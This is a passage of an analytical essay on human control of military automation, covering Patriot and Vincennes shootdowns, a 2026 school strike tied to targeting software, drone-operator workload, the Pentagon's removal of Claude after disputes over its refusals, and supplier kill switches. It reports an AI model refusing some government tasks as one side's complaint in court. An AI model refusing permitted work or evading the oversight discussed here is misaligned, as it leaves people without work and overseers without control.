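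Sometimes those records will be missing. If 47 drones out of 50 confirm a stop order, the other three may have crashed, lost their links or carried on attacking, and the commander can't tell which. Eurasia Review argues that an organisation should reduce a system's permissions when evidence is missing, even though the missing evidence doesn't prove that control has failed. In this example, the safe course is to launch no more drones and to keep people out of the area until the missing drones' timers have run out. If the drones have no timers, the commander has to wait until their batteries are certain to be flat, and someone then has to find the warheads.

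## Whether people use the control they have

A Patriot air-defence crew can overrule its computer and can call off an interceptor missile after launch. In the spring of 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait. The controls worked, but the crews did not use them in time because they did not realise that the computer was wrong.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake automation bias. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines it as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Operators watch the machine less closely and tend to accept its recommendations. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to explain how the two shootdowns happened.

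### Two friendly aircraft

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Shortly before midnight on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

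The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on types from all over the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification system, which answers a coded radio query to show that it is friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the aircraft around them.

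Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. The inquiry says about a minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification to its destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight. If the inquiry is right, the crew could have waited, and this would probably have saved the airmen, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". American investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

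Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But their units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

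An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because he doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. He is probably right about the reprimand, but the launch command was also badly designed. The order that made the launchers ready also worked as an order to fire, and a separate firing command would have let the officer do what he intended.

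### Why nobody questioned the computer

Most of Patriot's engagements were correct. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. The error rate per engagement was much higher, at 18 per cent, because American crews fired at only 11 targets and two were friendly aircraft.

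If Iraq had launched 900 missiles amid the same air traffic, two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. How far a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on how common real threats are among the harmless aircraft. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more friendly aircraft fly.

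Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to perform well, the Army gave the system less experienced crews and trained them less. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but instructors did not tell the crews. The training consisted largely of drills, and the Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

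The job is also hard to do well. The general who asked for Hawley's help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After watching a screen for hours while nothing happens, an operator has seconds to work out what the computer is doing and whether it is mistaken. Hawley concluded that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

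*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. One of its cases is the destroyer USS John McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The two explanations are compatible, and Hawley also blames the Pentagon's habit of fixing a design early and testing it with real users only near the end, when changes are expensive. Which cause gets the attention still matters, because retraining the Patriot crews would not have narrowed the computer's definition of a missile.

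### The USS Vincennes and a correct reading

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The crew made the mistakes, and the captain personally decided to fire.

The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Soon afterwards a sailor identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter from an identification signal that probably came from another aircraft. He had aimed the query at the airfield, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

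Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack. It was in fact climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. Three others on watch supported the report, though perhaps only because they had heard it. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had less than five minutes to decide, while his ship was turning hard in a gun battle with Iranian boats.

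Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and thought the altitude error was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. His opinion deserves some caution, because he had made similar mistakes in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first described the airliner as diving and outside its air corridor. The investigators found it climbing inside the corridor.

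The Vincennes already required human approval, so adding that requirement would have changed nothing. The captain needed a quick way to check what his crew were telling him. Crowe recommended considering a display that would show whether a contact was ascending or descending, so that the crew would not have to compare numbers during a battle to work it out.

### Petrov's doubt

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the best-known example of someone who was right to distrust a machine. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the Soviet military was on alert for retaliation because it had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

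Oko then reported four more launches. Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' missile warnings.

Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like and a second source to compare with the first. He also admitted that he had never been certain. He guessed correctly, but an officer who dismissed a real attack for similar reasons would be remembered very differently. Distrusting machines in general would not have served the Patriot crews well, since nine of their 11 engagements were against real missiles.

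### A school on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Reports have partly blamed Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, but the public evidence that Maven contributed is much weaker than the evidence that the target was wrong.

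The Pentagon has investigated the strike on an Iranian school, and members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had not released them by late September. The public knows about Maven's part in the strike mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Common Dreams later wrote that Pentagon investigators had "identified" excessive reliance on Maven, without mentioning that the officials were anonymous and the report unpublished.

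Anyone can check some of the facts about the strike. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017 and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. United Nations investigators also published a finding that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

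The unnamed officials told Bloomberg that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information, but the officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

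If the officials are right, this was an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff trusted the software to make a check it was not meant to make. It would also mean each group could assume another had made the check. Nobody had a reason to stop the missiles, even if they could have been recalled.

Speed made this worse. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and none of them reviewed the school. Spending an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take 25 analysts one 40-hour week, and the Pentagon probably had enough people to do that before the cuts. A fixed site that has been on file for years is about the easiest kind of target to check in advance,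 so the shortage of time came largely from choices about staffing and when to attack.

### Experiments on trust

In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system that they could accept or reject. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators worse at spotting an AI system's mistakes if it gave them confidence without showing them how the system fails.

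Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a more extreme case the same year, in simulated drone strikes. Participants judged whether a target was an enemy and then heard a robot's opinion, which was chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds more than half the time.

Both experiments used members of the public, who had little training and nobody's life at stake. Soldiers may do better because they know their equipment, or worse because they are tired and under fire. The Patriot record suggests that training can improve or worsen their performance.

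### How many drones one person can watch

Even an operator who is perfectly willing to overrule a machine needs time to look at it. The operator's workload is:

number of drones × alerts per drone per minute × minutes per alert

A workload of 1 means the operator is busy every second, and a workload above 1 means alerts arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Suppose each drone raises one alert every 10 minutes and each alert takes 15 seconds (0.25 minutes) to handle. With 200 drones, the workload is 200 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 5. Twenty alerts arrive each minute and the operator can handle four, so after 10 minutes 160 are waiting.

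The workload has to stay well below 1, because alerts come at random and sometimes bunch together. If *w* is the workload and every alert takes 15 seconds, the average wait before the operator looks at one is 15*w* / (2 × (1 − *w*)) seconds.

| Drones | Workload | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 7.5 seconds |
| 32 | 0.8 | 30 seconds |
| 38 | 0.95 | Nearly 2.5 minutes |
| 40 | 1 | Keeps growing |
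| 200 | 5 | Keeps growing, much faster |

Even 20 drones would be too many for one operator if any were about to strike. With 20, the wait and the check would take 22.5 seconds on average, but the operator who had to turn a drone away from a civilian van had only 12 seconds. Faults also tend to occur together. If an enemy jams 50 drones at once, the operator won't check the last one for more than 12 minutes.

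One operator could just keep up with the alerts from 200 drones by spending three seconds on each, but would then approve almost all of them unread. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" the targets that Ukraine's Avengers software finds. At 12,000 targets a week and two minutes each, checking them would keep about 2.4 people busy at all times. Five people always on duty could manage this with some slack, if Ukraine could spare them.

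Software could instead filter out nine alerts in ten, which would cut the workload for 200 drones to 0.5. The operator would then depend on the filter to recognise a serious problem. A very low workload brings back the boredom that troubled the Patriot crews, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the number of drones but doesn't guarantee that the operator is paying attention.

### What might help

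The Army has tried better training, with mixed results. Patriot trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. In a 2006 test of new software, with a larger command team making the firing decisions, Hawley found that friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had not learned the new system properly, so this is weak evidence against good training. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. Training seems to help most with mistakes that instructors have already seen.

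There is less direct evidence that better interfaces help, though a display marked "ascending" would plainly have been useful aboard the Vincennes. Palantir has added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already found some. The feature could save lives, but it could also make staff more likely to assume that the software has done the checking, even though they would have better reason to assume so than before.

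Giving each operator fewer machines would reduce the workload, but keeping it at 0.5 per operator would take ten people for 200 drones, which removes much of the reason for buying a swarm. It isn't sufficient either, since the crew that shot down the Tornado was supervising only one battery.

Other proposals, like Devitt's advance control directive, move the human decision to before launch. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar approach when one person commands many robots. They illustrate it with an imagined operation, which can't show whether real commanders would set good limits.

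The Tornado inquiry is better evidence. It concluded that the computer's criteria for identifying missiles should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might have kept the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile, however tired or trusting the crew were. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which work in much the same way.

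Such limits have to be maintained. Patriot's broad criteria were also set in advance, but nobody had narrowed them for the war in Iraq. The standby rule that followed the Tornado's loss failed because one ambiguous order could cancel it. For planned strikes, an armed force could block any target that nobody had checked against recent images in, say, the past six months. Under that rule, the school in Minab would have stayed off the target list until somebody checked it, even if everyone at Central Command had trusted Maven completely.

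## Whether militaries have taken embedded systems out again, and who can cut them off

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's AI model Claude from its networks in about seven months, while fighting a war with Iran. The removal took longer than the defence secretary had ordered but less time than some contractors had predicted. Armed forces have also given up weapons, including nuclear artillery shells and millions of mines, though several governments later changed their minds.

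### What Claude did for the Pentagon

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported military uses of Anthropic's Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies each signed an AI contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model (software that reads and writes text) publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

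Much of this work went through Maven, the targeting software. Analysts fed its satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Officials also used the software to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Palantir had built some of Maven's automated tasks with Anthropic's programming tool, so removing Claude also meant rebuilding parts of Maven.

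Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the company asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saw a threat in it. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as asking what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". Michael raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they had no alternative supplier.

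That month Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The Pentagon acted in stages, so news reports give different dates. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

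### Seven months to take it out

Some people who knew the Pentagon's networks thought six months was too short. Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor and has helped the military adopt chatbots, told Air Force Times in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. But a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models". Both could be right. Installing another model may take minutes, but the new one needs security approval, and staff have to rebuild whatever they had designed around the old one.

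Many staff didn't want to stop using Claude. One technologist told Air Force Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. Developers stood to lose software agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The information chief at another federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Other staff obeyed at once because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

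The Pentagon found replacements fairly quickly. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and by 1 May the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven part had finished "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both opinions may be accurate for the versions in use at the time.

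On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order and about a month after the 180-day limit, the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave no reason for the delay. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. This may be consistent with Michael's earlier statement that a tenth of the work remained. But the BBC's sources were anonymous, and Michael had good reason to describe the change as smooth.

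The removal took a little over half the time of Saunders's lower estimate. One likely reason is that he was talking about replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon mostly kept its systems and changed the model inside them. The Pentagon may also have hurried the security checks. The work on Maven may have been finished by early summer.

Withdrawing Claude continued to cause problems after the contract ended. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed this mainly on the restrictions around the Pentagon's own AI platform, so it is poor evidence that the replacement models are worse. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, said that people who had spent months learning where Claude went wrong would keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones. If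 she is right, staff supervise software worst just after a withdrawal, which is a reason not to withdraw a system in the middle of a war.

### The two sides in court

The Pentagon argued that a commander can't rely on software whose maker may decide that an operation breaks its terms. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the uses Anthropic forbids, but wanted the government to decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and his department, "not a tech company". The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s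 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. It considers mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. It also argued that Congress wrote the supply-chain laws for saboteurs and hostile states, not for a company that openly puts two limits in a contract.

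Hegseth had used two laws, so there were two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public views. She struck down one designation and the order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

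A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers technology that somebody could "manipulate" so that it stops working as it should. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense whenever it trains it to refuse a task. He accepted that the company's motives were "noble" but held that they made no difference. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

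The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after the Pentagon had installed it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The Pentagon is right that a refusal in the middle of a rescue or a raid could cost lives, and nobody can predict every refusal by a language model. But Anthropic put its two limits in writing before any operation began, so they were a poor example of an unexpected shutdown. The Pentagon also went on using Claude in a war for seven months after deciding it was too risky to keep. Either the danger was less urgent than the government claimed, or doing without Claude would have been even more dangerous. People who warn about entrenchment would expect the second explanation.

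On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

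Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities", supply-chain work or anything Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). This denial is narrower than October's statement that all use had stopped. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, says the company allows it, which fits better with the appeals court's description of only two prohibitions.

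### Software for analysts is easier to replace

Claude was planning and analysis software, and the Pentagon had not connected it to any weapon. Kahn compared it to a chatbot sitting on top of other programs, with no way to launch anything. Removing it did not ground any aircraft or leave any part of the front without soldiers. Some staff who lost it could do the same work more slowly in a spreadsheet, but a brigade that lost its attack drones could not make up for the loss that way.

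The Pentagon also replaced Claude with other language models. It now has several suppliers and probably depends on such models as much as before. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. The episode is therefore good evidence that a force can drop a product within months if rivals sell something similar, but it offers almost no evidence on whether a force could give up AI for targeting, let alone armed drones.

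In one respect this was a harder test than retiring an ordinary weapon, because the Pentagon did it at short notice, in wartime, and against the wishes of many of the software's users.

### Weapons that forces gave up

Armed forces have given up weapons for very different reasons, and how long they took depended mostly on whether they had a replacement.

| What the force gave up | Time taken | Substitute | Main reason |
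|---|---|---|---|
| American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, from September 1991 | About nine months to bring them home, over a decade to dismantle the last | Conventional weapons, and nuclear bombs on aircraft | The Soviet threat was collapsing |
| Anti-personnel mines, in states that joined the 1997 treaty | Up to four years to destroy stocks | Mines that a soldier sets off, anti-vehicle mines, artillery | Harm to civilians |
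| SWORDS armed robots, sent to Iraq in 2007 | Roughly a year from arrival to the end of funding | Soldiers with the same guns | Commanders did not trust them |
| The US Air Force's Predator drones | Seven years from the last delivery to retirement in 2018 | The Reaper | A better aircraft |

President George H. W. Bush announced the nuclear withdrawal on television on 27 September 1991, without a treaty or inspectors. The United States brought home about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and took tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush wanted to give Mikhail Gorbachev a reason to secure Soviet weapons while the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Gorbachev promised similar cuts eight days later. This is the best evidence that a force can give up a weapon built deeply into its plans, but the shells had already lost their purpose. For decades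 NATO had expected to use them if Soviet tanks broke through in Germany, and by the autumn of 1991 Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved.

The mine treaty is a harder test because many members still had a use for mines. Even so, they destroyed more than 55 million of them. A common substitute was a mine that explodes only when a soldier watching it presses a button, so these armies put a person back in control of a detonation that a pressure plate used to trigger. This costs more because someone has to keep watch.

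The Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. They were small tracked vehicles, each carrying a machine gun that a soldier fired by remote control. In 2008 an Army official mentioned that a gun had moved when nobody intended it to, and press reports wrongly turned this into a withdrawal from the battlefield. The manufacturer replied that the robots were still in Iraq and that the unintended movements had happened in earlier tests, from causes such as a loose wire, but people often cite SWORDS as the armed robot that the Army pulled out after it pointed its gun at friendly troops. In Iraq the robots mostly sat in fixed positions and, as far as anyone has reported, never fired at an enemy. The Army then stopped funding the project. No unit depended on the three robots, so they were very easy to give up.

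The Air Force retired the Predator, an armed drone, without becoming less dependent on drones. It moved Predator crews to the Reaper, which flies faster and carries far more weapons, and their careers continued much as before. When the Air Force later tried to stop buying Reapers, Congress funded more.

These examples can't show how often militaries manage to withdraw a weapon, because cases where they wanted to but couldn't are harder to find and count.

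Some of these decisions were later reversed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine has said that it is suspending the treaty, although a country at war cannot withdraw under its terms until the fighting ends. Finland had joined only in 2012, after years of arguing that it needed mines to defend its long border with Russia, and it finished destroying about a million of them in 2015. Over the next ten years Russia became more aggressive. Formal withdrawal took Finland six months, but it also needed new mines to replace those it had destroyed.

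The nuclear withdrawal has partly reversed too. The US Navy is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, and in 2023 Russia said it had moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus. Armed ground robots have also come back, and Ukraine uses them to hold trenches. So a military can withdraw a weapon, but the withdrawal lasts only while the military believes it can manage without it. If a government gives up a type of autonomous weapon in peacetime, its generals will probably ask for it back when a rival threatens.

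### A clause against the supplier's switch

The Pentagon chose to remove Claude. Michael had feared that Anthropic might withdraw it first, which NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed three months after the blacklisting, is meant to prevent. It requires security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Suppliers also may not change such a system significantly without the government's knowledge and approval.

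The directive's wording leaves some doubt about whether a supplier could have a government-approved shut-off. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's official summary, applies the approval condition to every action, so nobody may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". On the stricter reading, a supplier must not have the means to do any of these, even with approval.

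How an agency would meet that test depends on how the supplier could interfere. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can close the account, and the government can only sue afterwards under its contract. An agency can avoid this by running a copy on its own machines, and it can deal with harmful updates by testing each one before installing it. Refusals that the company has trained into the model are harder to remove because they come with every copy, and this kind of interference persuaded the appeals court.

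The White House memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies, including subcontractors. But an agency can grant itself an exception for up to a year if it needs the company for national security. An agency might need one because removing a system can be slow, as it was with Claude.

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, summarised the rule as no "kill switches". He thinks it leaves open the bigger question of whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the military may do with a system. He would have Congress decide. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, asked in the same article how the United States benefits from losing the technology of one of the world's leading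 AI companies.

The clause could also get in the way of safety. Suppose a company discovers on a Saturday that its latest update makes drones ignore stop orders. The company understands the fault better than anyone in the Pentagon, but it can't disable the software without permission. The commander may know, as the company does not, that 40 of those drones are protecting a convoy at that moment. The commander should therefore decide, provided that the company must report the fault at once and approval takes minutes. If approval takes until Monday, the clause makes the drones more dangerous.

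The memorandum covers AI systems, so it would probably apply to the software that flies a drone but not to an ordinary satellite link. The best-known case of a supplier limiting a military operation involved a satellite link.

### Starlink, on and off

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's army came to depend on it within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022, because Russia had disrupted other networks and found Starlink's narrow beams hard to jam. Ukrainian units used it to talk to headquarters, share drone video and, later, steer drones.

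In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work there, and the attack failed. Walter Isaacson first wrote, in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson then corrected this to say that coverage around Crimea had never been on, and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk did order a shutdown in autumn 2022, in parts of southern Ukraine where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX disputed the report.

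People who feared that an attack on Crimea might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons could see Musk's refusal as a sensible check. For Ukraine, a foreign businessman had vetoed a lawful attack on warships that were firing missiles at its cities. Ukrainian voters could not hold him accountable, and he did not need approval from any American official. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave Washington more say over the terms.

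By early 2026 Russia was also using Starlink, on terminals bought through other countries. It mounted some on attack drones, so operators could watch live video and control the drones far behind the front. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX first cut off terminals that were moving too fast to be on the ground. In February it limited service in Ukraine to terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities. Russian units lost their connections within days, and Russian military bloggers complained about the confusion. Some Ukrainian soldiers with unregistered terminals also lost theirs. Ukrainian troops retook some ground in the south that month, and analysts gave the cut-off part of the credit, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other events.

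This time Ukraine was glad that SpaceX could do it. The company had the same power in 2022, and each government's opinion of that power depended on which side it was hurting.

A cut-off like this is a crude way to stop weapons. SpaceX can't see what each terminal is attached to, so a drone in flight loses its link, as it would under jamming, and its operator can no longer call off the attack. The cut-off also gave Russia another reason to build drones that need no link, like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia that July, although nobody has shown that it led Russia to build them.

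### Could Washington switch off an F-35?

Nearly 20 countries fly or have ordered the F-35, an American fighter. After the Trump administration paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians began to ask whether it could also disable their countries' F-35s. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was "more than just a rumour", but offered no proof. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no such switch, and the Belgian and Swiss defence authorities said their aircraft could operate without American permission.

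There is no public evidence of a literal off switch, and there are reasons to doubt one exists. An enemy who found it could ground the American fleet too, and a leak revealing it would ruin Lockheed Martin's foreign sales. But a buyer that can't inspect all the software has to take the absence of a switch partly on trust.

The buyers' dependence on American support is much better documented. The jet compares the radar signals it detects with a library of known threats, and American facilities prepare that library for most customers, partly in joint laboratories. Spare parts come from a shared international pool that the United States manages. The maintenance software connects to American servers. Israel negotiated more freedom than other buyers to add its own systems and do its own maintenance.

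| What Washington could withhold | Effect on the buyer's F-35s | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| A permission signal (no public evidence that one exists) | They could not fly or fight | At once |
| Updates to the threat library | They fly, but may not recognise new enemy radars | Weeks to months |
| Spare parts | Fewer of them can fly | Months |
| Replacement jets | The buyer can't make up its losses | Years |

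Suppose a country with 40 working jets loses access to spare parts, and each month 5 per cent of the jets still flying need a part it can't get. It would have about 22 working jets after a year and about 12 after two. Taking parts from grounded jets would slow the decline. Iran did this with the American F-14s it bought before its 1979 revolution, and it kept some of them flying for more than 40 years without official American support. The F-35 depends far more on software, so it would probably lose its value in combat sooner. Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested in February 2026 that Europeans could "jailbreak" the jet like a phone, but he did not explain how.

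Cutting off parts and updates therefore can't stop an attack that is already under way, and a government that needed its jets for a three-week war might barely notice. It works better as a threat during a long war or before one starts. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and Turkey has never received the jets it had already paid for.

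This dependence gives the United States a useful check on what buyers do with its weapons. Campaigners who want to stop an ally from bombing civilians often ask Washington to use that check. But a change of mood in Washington could also weaken the air force of a small country that bought the jets to deter Russia, just when the country needed them.

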